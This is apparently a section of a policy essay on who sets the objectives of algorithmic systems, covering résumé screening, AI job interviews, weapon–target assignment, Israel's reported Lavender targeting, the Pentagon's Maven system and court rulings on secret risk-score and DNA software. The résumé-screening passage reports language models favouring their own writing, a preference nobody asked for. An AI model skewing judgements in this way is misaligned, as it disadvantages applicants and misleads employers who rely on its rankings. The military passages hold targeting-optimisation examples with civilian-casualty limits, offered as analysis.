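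The audit also didn't check combinations of race and gender, and this omission can hide a large gap. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups take a test, and 50 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 35 Black women pass. Women pass at 85% of the men's rate, and Black applicants at 85% of the white rate, so the test satisfies the rule for both gender and race. But Black women pass at only 70% of the rate of everyone else. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on hiring systems, describes a similar result from an audit of about 497,000 records from a public employment service, in which overall equality concealed gaps by age, salary and combinations of groups.

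The test's result also depends on the cutoff. Suppose men's and women's scores both follow a bell curve, but the women's average is lower by a fifth of a standard deviation. At a cutoff that half of the men pass, 42% of the women pass, and the ratio is 0.84. At a stricter cutoff that 16% of the men pass, only 11.5% of the women do, and the ratio falls to 0.73. The model the auditors studied most closely met the rule up to about the 80th percentile, so an employer that interviewed only the top 5% couldn't rely on that result. The company did say it kept testing its models on real applicants after release.

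The rule can remove the need to show that a test works, because the guidelines require an employer to prove validity only if its test produces unequal results. Selecting applicants at random would usually pass. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) warns about AI résumé screeners that look neutral only because they are bad at judging competence. Biased records can also make a model look fair. The paper describes work by Sariola and colleagues on age discrimination, in which models looked fair by the usual measures until the researchers corrected for bias in the outcomes they were testing against and found a gap of ten percentage points.

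LinkedIn needed a different constraint because it ranks people instead of passing or failing them. For each search, it calculated the share of women among all the candidates who met the recruiter's criteria and kept roughly that share throughout the ranking. If 40% of those candidates were women, the first five results had to include at least two women and the first ten at least four. In a three-week trial in 2018, LinkedIn gave the new ranking to a random half of the recruiters taking part. With it, 95% of searches had representative results, compared with 33% under the old ranking. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates accepted did not change significantly. LinkedIn then gave the new ranking to every recruiter who used the product.

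Geyik and colleagues attribute the choice to LinkedIn's mission and demand from its customers. Recruiters could still shape the outcome through their search terms. If a search for ten years of unbroken experience finds a pool that is 10% women, a list with 10% women counts as representative.

### Giving a model credit for learning

Changing the objective can also change who gets an interview. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2022) compared two kinds of résumé screener, using recruitment records for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. The conventional screener picked the applicants who seemed most likely to be hired if interviewed. It improved on the company's existing hiring rate but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

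The other screener gave applicants extra credit when the company knew little about people like them. The invented figures below show how this works. The uncertainty is one standard error, a measure of how far off an estimate is likely to be.

| Applicant's background | Past interviews | Share hired | Uncertainty | Share plus uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2,000 | 20% | 0.9 points | 20.9% |
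| Unfamiliar | 25 | 16% | 7.3 points | 23.3% |

A conventional model always picks the familiar background, so the company never finds out whether the 16% was bad luck. The exploring model picks the unfamiliar background. If the company interviews 400 people with that background and still hires only 16% of them, the uncertainty shrinks to 1.8 points and the total to 17.8%, and the model goes back to picking the familiar background. If the rate is 25% instead, the company has found good applicants it would otherwise have missed.

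In the study, the exploring screener chose a more diverse group of applicants than the company had, with a higher hiring rate. Both screeners learned from the same company's records, so the difference came from what they were designed to select for. But "quality" in this study still means that the company's own interviewers decided to hire the applicant. Exploration can correct a recruiter's ignorance about a group, but the model will also learn any prejudice the interviewers have.

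### Job descriptions as objectives

An employer that screens applicants with a language model may not need data on past outcomes. It supplies the job description, the résumés and an instruction such as "score each applicant from 1 to 10 for fit with this role". The job description then serves as the target variable. A line such as "must have a nursing licence" acts as a constraint, and "send me the best twenty" sets the cutoff. A hiring manager can change the objective by editing a sentence, which seems to give the employer more control than it had over a vendor's conventional model.

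Words such as "fit" and "strong communicator" are vague, so the model interprets them using preferences it acquired in training. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) reports one that nobody had asked for, a preference for the model's own writing. The researchers took 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools were common, had several language models produce their own versions, and asked the models to judge the results. Most of the models strongly preferred their own versions to the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for content quality.

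Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring for 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. If 20 of every 100 human-written résumés made the shortlist, about 25 to 32 of every 100 written with the model would. The gap was largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

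Some of this may be a general preference for AI-polished writing. GPT-4o strongly preferred its own résumés to human ones, but did not consistently prefer them to other models' résumés. DeepSeek-V3 did favour its own résumés over other models'. Either way, a screener with this preference gives an advantage to applicants who use the right software.

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies, telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from and judge only its substance, and combining the model's votes with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing. These cut the preference for AI-written résumés by between 17% and 63%. An employer can therefore regain some control over what the model selects for by giving it a better instruction, but only if the employer knows about the preference. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave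 differently. The researchers expect the basic situation to last because applicants and employers both keep using these tools.

Language models can also pick up older prejudices. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan, which found that résumé screening with language models reproduced many of the race and gender gaps of earlier hiring software. This can happen even if the employer asks only for the best applicant and doesn't want race to matter.

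### Whose success an AI interview measures

Employers have also begun to use AI for the interview itself. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied this with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits call-centre staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. They randomly assigned 67,056 applications to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the human recruiters. In every case a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test, then decided whether to make an offer.

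The AI therefore changed the evidence but did not formally change the objective, which PSG had already set. PSG's recruiters rated applicants on their customer service experience, their English, their risk of leaving soon, and whether their salary expectations fitted the wage on offer. The jobs paid roughly $280 to $435 a month, and expecting more counted against an applicant.

Of the applicants assigned to a human interviewer, 8.70% received an offer, compared with 9.73% of those assigned to the AI. The AI group was also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to start and last at least a month. Most of PSG's recruiters had expected AI interviews to be lower in quality.

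Random assignment should have made the two groups equally good on average, so the extra offers need explaining. Recruiters may have applied a lower cutoff to people they had not interviewed themselves, or the AI may have brought out strengths that human interviewers missed. The later results favour the second explanation. Among people who accepted an offer, those whom the AI had interviewed were 6% more likely to be in the job a month later. In a 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the productivity of the people hired did not fall.

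PSG judges the quality of its hiring by whether workers start the job and stay for a month. These measures make sense for a recruitment company and its clients in an industry where, by some estimates, up to 60% of workers leave each year. But they don't show whether the workers were better off, since someone may stay for a month because the job is good or because they need the money.

The researchers did ask applicants about the interviews. Satisfaction was about the same in both groups, and 3.3% of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a person. When offered a choice, 78% chose the AI. These answers are encouraging, but only 14% of the people who received the survey completed it. Some applicants also had trouble with the AI interview: 5% ended it because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and 7% had technical problems.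 The paper discloses that Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to PSG after the study ended.

An AI interview can also add a criterion that nobody wrote down, which is willingness to do one. *Better Together* (2025) reports an experiment in which employers advertised four real jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview. Only 1,108 completed it. Some of the others may have lacked time or a quiet room, or disliked the idea, though an employer might assume they were less keen on the job.

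Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* explains that employers can treat an applicant's preference for a human or an AI interviewer as information about ability. In the Philippine experiment, applicants who chose the AI had lower average language and analytical scores than those who chose a person. An employer that knew this could mark applicants down for choosing the AI, although most of them probably thought they were only picking a convenient way to be interviewed.

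## How armed forces set target criteria, values and limits

Military planners assign numerical values to targets, at least in research papers, whereas employers seldom put a number on what a good employee is worth. Planners need these values to solve the weapon–target assignment problem, a standard problem in which they must decide which of their available weapons to fire at which targets.

### Two weapons and two targets

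Let V_j be the value the planner gives to target j, and p_ij the probability that weapon i destroys it. Let x_ij be 1 if the plan sends weapon i at target j, and 0 if it doesn't. If each weapon succeeds or fails independently, the planner chooses the x's to minimise

Σ_j V_j × Π_i (1 − p_ij)^(x_ij).

The product is the chance that every weapon sent at target j fails, so the sum is the expected value of the targets that survive. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (2026) uses this objective, and V_j sets the order of priority. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) maximises expected damage instead, which leads to the same plan because the total value of the targets is fixed.

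Suppose a planner has one cruise missile and one drone, and two targets, a radar station and a communications building. The missile has an 80% chance of destroying the radar and a 60% chance of destroying the building. The drone's chances are 50% and 40%. The planner values the radar at 10. The table gives the expected surviving value of the targets under each plan for four values of the building, with the best plan in bold.

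| Plan | Building worth 2 | Building worth 5 | Building worth 20 | Building worth 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the radar | **3.0** | 6.0 | 21.0 | 41.0 |
| Missile at radar, drone at building | 3.2 | **5.0** | 14.0 | 26.0 |
| Drone at radar, missile at building | 5.8 | 7.0 | **13.0** | 21.0 |
| Both at the building | 10.5 | 11.2 | 14.8 | **19.6** |

If the building is given a value of 2, it is not attacked. At 5 it is attacked with the drone, at 20 with the missile, and at 40 with both, in which case the radar is not attacked. The weapons and their accuracy are the same in every column, so the differences come entirely from the value someone entered for the building.

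Limits matter as much as values. Suppose people live next to the building, and the planner estimates that the missile would kill six of them and the drone would kill one. With the building worth 20, a limit of five expected civilian deaths rules out the best plan, so the planner has to send the drone at the building and the missile at the radar. If a commander raises the limit to ten, the planner sends the missile at the building again.

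The formula itself doesn't include civilian deaths. If the limit is five, a plan that would kill five civilians scores the same as one that would kill none, provided both destroy the same targets. A planner could instead add a penalty for each death to the objective. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) does this for weapons, adding the cost of each one used to the value of the surviving targets, so that the program saves an expensive missile when a cheap one would do nearly as well. The same method would work for civilian deaths, but a commander would have to put in writing how large the penalty for each death should be.

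Working systems may not solve the problem in its original form. Solving that form exactly for 200 weapons and 200 targets takes at least several tens of minutes, so engineers reformulate the problem or use a good approximation. Any software that ranks targets still needs a source for its priorities.

### Where the values and limits come from

In US practice, a commander's staff start from the aims of the campaign. They identify the targets the enemy most needs, then choose those whose loss would most help their own side. The resulting target lists serve as V. Rules of engagement set the constraints by defining whom and what a force may attack. Commanders can add a limit on expected civilian deaths, or require a more senior officer's approval above some number.

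Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, similarly divide the work into prediction, which fills in missing information such as whether a vehicle is a tank, and judgement, which settles what each outcome is worth. Machine learning has made prediction easier. They expect this to make human judgement more valuable in war because the two are used together, much as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. In their view, the most important judgement is defining the objective, meaning an operation's aims and limits. AI is little help with that choice, because it depends on political preferences and moral values.

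Goldfarb and Lindsay also argued, however, that if people can specify their judgement in advance, one decision at the top can govern a very large number of cases, with machines carrying it out. If cases differ too much for that, junior personnel have to use their own judgement each time. Goldfarb and Lindsay expected most of war to be like this, because combat data are unreliable and the goals are often in dispute. They also warned that when the goal is clear but the data are poor, a machine may follow the goal exactly as set and still hit the wrong people.

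### The Israeli systems in Gaza

Accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers suggest that Israel's targeting in Gaza relied heavily on judgement specified in advance. Abraham (2024) interviewed the officers, who had worked with AI targeting systems during the war that began in October 2023, for *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call. The officers were anonymous, and Fortune (2024) cautioned that their accounts were unverified. The details of scores, limits and review times below come from these accounts.

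The officers said a system called Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said a second system, Where's Daddy?, tracked the people Lavender had marked and alerted the army when they came home, often to their families. A third system, the Gospel, also called Habsora, proposed buildings to bomb. According to The Conversation, an earlier +972 report described it as producing targets "almost automatically".

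Lavender learned from the records of people the army already considered militants, then searched for similar patterns in everyone else. Its target variable was therefore the army's own record of who was a militant. One source who had worked with the data scientists was uneasy because they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. That choice widened the definition of a militant before anyone had picked a cutoff.

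At its peak the list held 37,000 people, but one officer explained that the number kept changing depending on where the army set the cutoff. When the definition was broad, the system flagged police officers and civil defence staff, who helped the Hamas government but posed little danger to soldiers. The testimony places the decision about the cutoff within the army but does not identify who made it. Officers did recall pressure from above to find more targets. One described adding about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of strikes had fallen. As with Virginia's quota for low-risk offenders, the desired number came before the decision about whom to include.

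About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt its lists. If the same rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were not militants.

The 90% is also an average, so the lowest-scoring names may be less reliable than that. Suppose a list of 10,000 people is 95% right, and someone lowers the cutoff and adds another 10,000, of whom only 85% are militants. The full list is 90% right, but a person in the second half is three times as likely to be there by mistake as a person in the first. And if the people checking the sample used the same loose definition as the training data, they might have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification.

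The officers said that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed strikes on junior members even if it expected a strike to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. For a senior commander, the limit could reach 100, and a report carried by Nordot gives the example of an apartment block that the army flattened on 31 October. One officer told Abraham that the army's international-law department had never before approved such high limits so broadly.

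These limits probably mattered more than Lavender's errors. If 100 strikes on supposed junior members each killed 15 bystanders, the most allowed under a limit of 15, and Lavender was right 90% of the time, the strikes would kill 90 militants, ten men marked by mistake and 1,500 bystanders. A perfect version of Lavender would have spared the ten men and the 150 bystanders around them. Cutting the limit to five, with the same number of strikes, would have spared 1,000 bystanders. These figures are maximums, not counts of actual deaths, but they suggest that people debating the software's accuracy can overlook most of the harm.

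Whether a strike met the limit also depended on a prediction of how many people were at home. According to Abraham's sources, the army often took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had left. If half had gone, a house that normally held ten people counted as holding five. Such an estimate can be right on average but badly wrong for a particular house, since families tend to leave or stay together. If all ten people had stayed, a strike on the house would still have met a limit of five.

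Other choices also increased the danger to civilians. Targets were easier to find at home, but bombing them there endangered their families. The officers also said the army used cheaper, unguided bombs on junior members because it didn't want to spend expensive ones on them. In the weapon–target formula, this happens when the objective includes the cost of weapons but civilian deaths count only above a limit.

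Israel's army disputes much of this. In a statement to the Guardian, it denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The army says that the output is advisory and that people decide, a position The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) also reported. According to the army, analysts have to check each target independently, and officers weigh the expected harm to civilians for each strike, with no blanket allowance for a category of target.

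The two accounts may disagree less about the software than they appear to. A database that ranks people by how many signs of membership they show could be described as either a reference tool or a predictive one. The accounts do conflict over what officers did with it, and that could be resolved only with the army's own logs.

Lavender, one of Kasy's own examples, fits the claim about inputs but can't test it, because the army both held the data and employed the analysts. According to the testimony, the army's choice of objective was a set of choices by different people who worked for it. Data scientists shaped the definition of a militant, lawyers approved the civilian limits, and at least one officer enlarged the list because strikes were running low.

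### The Maven Smart System

The United States buys its main targeting software, the Maven Smart System, from Palantir. The system succeeds Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. It draws on more than 150 kinds of sensors, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven works, drawing partly on a talk that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave at a Palantir conference in March 2026. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one map. When a commander picks a target on the screen, the software identifies the unit best placed to strike it and proposes a course of action, including the munitions and the direction of attack. After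 the strike, it can review damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes. Commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems to do this.

Proposing a unit and a munition for each target is a version of the weapon–target problem, and Palantir's engineers presumably decide how the software solves it. The targets' values are set before this step. In late 2024, Anthropic's language model Claude was added to Palantir's system. Commanders can ask the combined system for targets of a certain kind, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and have it rank them by strategic importance.

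The commander chooses the category, but it's less clear who decides what "strategic importance" means. A staff officer may have entered explicit values for each type of target. If the language model ranks targets from a written instruction, it has as much room to interpret the phrase as it would "fit" in a job description. A commander who knows the campaign well would notice a minor depot ranked above an air-defence headquarters. Small differences halfway down a list of several hundred targets would be much harder to notice, and they can decide what gets struck that day.

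Model suppliers can also try to restrict what their models do. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then barred the company and recruited others, including OpenAI.

There is good evidence that Maven played a part in the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said on 11 March that AI tools helped sift through vast amounts of data in seconds. According to the White House, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about one every four minutes.

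The number of those targets that Maven proposed is far less certain. OODA Loop, relaying a press report, links the system to the 1,000 targets that US forces hit in the first 24 hours, but the account of Maven's role comes from three unnamed people. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reports that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Military planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets long before the war.

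*The First AI-Driven War?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) quotes Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, telling Bloomberg TV that people will remember Iran as the first large combat operation "really driven" by AI. He was describing a Palantir product. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that several armed forces have used AI in targeting for years, and that the new element in Iran appeared to be the scale and pace of the American and Israeli strikes.

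On this evidence, Maven doesn't fit Kasy's claim neatly. Palantir owns the software and another company owns the language model, but the military supplies the intelligence, picks the kinds of targets and sets the limits on harm. The companies mostly influence the ranking and how the options appear on the screen. That influence may be considerable, but it doesn't include deciding the war's aims.

### What the US directive leaves to people

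The main American policy on weapons that choose their own targets is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 version. According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, the phrase has been central to the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. That diplomatic role may be one reason to keep the wording.

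The directive distinguishes weapons mainly by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. One particular column of tanks would be a specific group, but "any tank of this model" is too general to count. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets itself once someone has activated it.

| Example | Who selects the target | Senior review required |
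|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a tank column an operator has picked | Operator | No |
| Drone that searches an area and attacks any tank of a given model | Weapon | Yes |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision | Weapon | No |
| Software that ranks targets for a commander | Commander | Probably not |

The senior review happens twice, before formal development and again before the weapon goes into use. Each time, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. They check, among other things, that it will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended and that, if it can't, it will stop or request further instructions. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms or its intended targets requires a new review. American officials who changed the cutoffs of criminal risk scores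 did not have to pass a similar review.

The directive doesn't ban any kind of weapon, as Lawfare points out, although people inside and outside the Pentagon often think it does. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review, or those that did had received waivers.

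The directive sets no minimum accuracy, no maximum number of civilian deaths and no minimum time for approving a target, which were among the choices that mattered most in the Israeli testimony. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the aims of the mission, which rules out reaching zero risk by never attacking. This implies a relative weight for wrongful and missed attacks, but the directive leaves commanders and the rules of engagement to determine it.

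The last row of the table matters most for Maven. The directive exempts systems that are not weapons, and a program that recommends targets to a commander is probably one of these. Even if the program counted as part of a weapon, the directive would class it as semi-autonomous as long as it only found and prioritised targets and an operator kept control over which ones to attack. By the same reasoning, an American version of Lavender would not need senior review, no matter how briefly the officers looked at each name.

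These terms may change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required an annual review. The update must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the memorandum places accountability for military AI within that chain and not with outside regulators. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions, because people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. The question is becoming more pressing as the Pentagon organises a command for such weapons, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed two months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

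### Whether approval works at speed

The American directive and the Israeli army's statement both rely on a person to approve the target. The testimony about Lavender is the most direct evidence of how that approval can fail. Ednews carried one officer's account of spending 20 seconds on each of dozens of targets a day, with "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

According to Abraham's sources, officers used those seconds mainly to check that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their lower ranks. Suppose Lavender marks 100 people, ten of them wrongly. If five of the ten are women, the check removes five mistakes, and about 5% of the remaining names are wrong. If all ten are men who have a militant's old phone or a similar name, the check removes none of the mistakes.

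The army could have spent longer reviewing each name. At 20 seconds each, approving 37,000 names takes one person about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, it takes about 12,300 hours, or a month's work for 50 people. An officer may have only minutes before a target leaves, but the army can decide whether someone belongs to an armed group before he gets home. The short review looks more like a choice about how much a mistake mattered than something the technology required.

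More time helps only if the reviewer can learn something new. On the first day of the Iran war, a US cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The site had once belonged to a military base, and American intelligence maps still showed it that way. Klare considers it unclear whether AI played any part. According to Klare, a preliminary military assessment found that the school had got onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but officials told the New York Times that the cause was more likely human error than new technology. In either case, an officer who checked the target against the same outdated map would have approved it.

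*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a commentary by an American officer, describes the same problem without any AI. Ramos recalls leading a platoon in a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two American soldiers.

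Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions but never make them, because close combat requires an understanding of people and context that AI lacks. The story only partly supports this, since a trained officer with experienced soldiers and several sources of information still got it wrong, and Ramos accepts that software for spotting contradictions between the sources might have helped. The story is better evidence that approval fails when all the information supports the same conclusion, whether a person or a machine approves.

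Many observers worry about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House fears that approving targets could become "a mere formality". The research on courts suggests this isn't inevitable, since judges in Kentucky and Dane County mostly kept deciding as they had before.

But those judges had the case file and could hear from a defence lawyer, so the score was only one of several pieces of information. A targeting officer may see only what the software has put together, and nobody speaks for the person on the list. Albright's explanation for Kentucky was that a recommendation protects judges from blame. An officer under pressure to find more targets has at least as much reason to want that protection.

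This suggests that Goldfarb and Lindsay's forecast was half right. If the testimony is accurate, human judgement about goals mattered enormously in Gaza, because a few decisions about definitions and limits applied to tens of thousands of people. But they also expected easier prediction to increase the demand for judgement lower in the chain of command, and the officer with 20 seconds per target could exercise almost none. Even when judgement becomes more valuable, an army at war may be unwilling to allow time for it.

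The share of proposed targets that officers reject would be the most useful figure for judging how well approval works, but no army seems to publish it, and a low rate could mean either careless officers or excellent software. A better test would be to plant known mistakes in a target list during an exercise. Armed forces could include 50 schools and clinics among 1,000 proposed targets, for example, and compare how many the officers catch at 20 seconds per target and at 20 minutes.

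## How secrecy protects control

People who want to challenge a system's objective first have to find out what it is. The organisations that build and use these systems can withhold several kinds of information, and withholding each kind blocks a different challenge.

| Item withheld | What outsiders cannot do without it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fact of use | Object at all | Employers who screen résumés with software and don't tell applicants |
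| Training data | Check what the target variable really records | Lavender's list of known militants |
| Weights | Work out how much each fact about a person counted | COMPAS |
| Code | Check that the program does what its documents describe | TrueAllele, a DNA-matching program |
| Cutoffs and decision rules | See where a person's treatment changes | ICE's software, which stopped recommending release in 2017 |
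| Validation results | Judge how often the system is wrong | The Israeli army's check of several hundred Lavender names |

An owner can publish some parts of a system's design and hide others. Northpointe discloses what COMPAS predicts and which topics are used in each score, but it keeps the weights secret. The formula might depend mainly on past crimes, or mainly on answers to questions such as how hard the person finds it to get a job above minimum wage. Both versions would predict rearrest, but most people would consider them very different policies.

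### What the court decided in Loomis

The best-known American ruling on a secret risk score is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His COMPAS risk scores were high on all three scales. The trial judge cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and his record, in ruling out probation. His sentences totaled six years in prison and five years of supervision.

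Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he couldn't check the accuracy of a secret formula, that a score based on groups denied him an individual sentence, and that the score improperly took his sex into account.

The court ruled against him. He had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, and could have corrected any wrong answers. The trial judge had also said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

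But the court did limit how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score can't be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. Judges must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any report that includes COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that:

- the company has relied on trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores;
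- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk;
- it compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring;
- its developers meant it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

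The last warning is about the objective itself. Sentencing is also meant to punish and deter, and a prediction of rearrest is a poor guide to how much punishment someone deserves. The court could see this without knowing how the tool weighted its inputs.

Secrecy was a bigger obstacle in the dispute over how COMPAS used sex. Loomis thought that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. Neither side could prove its claim. The court ruled that using gender made the scores more accurate, without establishing how COMPAS used it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". Northpointe had offered to file a brief about the tool, but the court had refused.

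In its piece *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, equivant welcomed the ruling as permission to keep using COMPAS in sentencing. ProPublica doubted that judges could follow the warnings in practice, in a report that Urban Milwaukee reprinted as *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*. A judge can learn from the warnings to trust the score less, but not how much less, or whether a particular defendant's score is likely to be too high or too low.

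The court also seems too optimistic that a defendant can protect himself by checking the inputs. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who lost his chance of parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. He noticed the mistake on his form only afterwards, and couldn't get the decision changed because he couldn't show that the mistake had affected his score.

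### Whether vendors need the secret

A privilege is a legal right to withhold evidence that a court could otherwise demand. Wexler's *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* argues that trade secrets should have no privilege in criminal cases, because it has no good historical basis, harms defendants and protects secrets more strongly than trade secret law itself does. The privilege is also unnecessary, since defendants rarely want to start a rival software company, and a judge can use a protective order to let the defence's expert see the secret and punish anyone who passes it on. Companies that sue each other already exchange secrets this way.

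The argument for secrecy is that it protects investment. The law blog Written Description (2017), in its review of Wexler, points out that companies have had more reason to rely on trade secrets since a 2014 Supreme Court decision made software harder to patent. A company might spend less on a product if every trial let another expert see the code. Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, also argues that experts should establish a program's reliability by running it on data and checking whether it gets the right answer, rather than by reading its code.

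Natalie Ram argues that developers would still produce useful forensic tools without trade secrecy. The argument that secrecy is needed to encourage investment seems even weaker for risk scores. Rudin and colleagues cite studies in which simple models, using age and number of past crimes, predicted reoffending as accurately as complex ones. Academics have built such models at no cost to the courts.

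### Rulings on access to the code

Most of the litigation over code concerns DNA software, which doesn't predict behaviour but does rely on "contestable choices, parameters, and assumptions", according to *Trade Secrecy and Innovation in Forensic Technology* (2022). The argument about secrecy is much the same as for software that predicts behaviour.

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett*, decided by the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court in 2021, prosecutors accused Pickett of firing into a crowd and killing someone. Cybergenetics' TrueAllele software linked his DNA to a revolver and a ski mask. His lawyers asked for the source code before they cross-examined the company's founder, Mark Perlin. Cybergenetics offered to let an expert read it under supervision and take only handwritten notes, with an automatic $1,000,000 penalty for any breach. Perlin estimated that reading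 all 170,000 lines would take about eight and a half years.

The appeal judges ordered access to the code under a protective order and held that defendants must first show a particular need for it. Trial judges should consider whether the request has a rational basis, including support from experts; how specific it is; how to protect the company's property; and anything else particular to the case.

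The judges were influenced by what had happened in New York City, where the medical examiner's office had used its own DNA program in thousands of prosecutions. After a federal judge released the code, a review found that the program didn't work as intended, and the city stopped using it.

Some of the other evidence is disputed. STRmix (2021), the maker of a rival program, complained that briefs in the case made incorrect statements about its product. Prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration in New Jersey TrueAllele source code* (2021). In January 2025, lawyers for the State of New Jersey told another court that a defence expert had misrepresented the findings of code reviews.

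Many other courts have sided with the vendors. ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice* lists four states whose courts refused defendants access to forensic code. Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) counts nine appeals over whether TrueAllele is reliable enough to use in court, including one that Louisiana's Supreme Court decided in 2025, and the company won all nine.

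The latest ruling came in March 2026, when the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit decided *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2026). Anderson faced a gun charge, and the program TrueAllele had found strong evidence of his DNA on the weapon. The court refused him the source code because his lawyers already had the algorithm and a log of changes and bug fixes. They could also have run the program themselves on about 27,000 other DNA profiles. A defence expert testified that software averages six errors per thousand lines, which would mean about 1,000 errors in a program of TrueAllele's size. This didn't persuade the judges, partly because the defence's experts had seen the code in another case and the defence still hadn't linked that average to a specific problem.

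Even this ruling relied on more openness than Loomis got. He could neither see the formula nor run COMPAS with different answers. The Wisconsin court didn't have to decide whether COMPAS would pass a test of scientific reliability, because the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing.

Testing without disclosure, the remedy vendors prefer, would also reveal far more about a risk score than about DNA software. If a score is a weighted sum of five inputs, someone who could change one input at a time and see the exact total could work out the formula in six runs.

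### The Houston teachers

Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, software from the company SAS that compared their students' test results with a prediction based on earlier tests. In 2012 the district announced a goal of dismissing 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets and withheld them from both the district and the teachers, according to Courthouse News. The district therefore could not check the calculations it was prepared to use in dismissing teachers.

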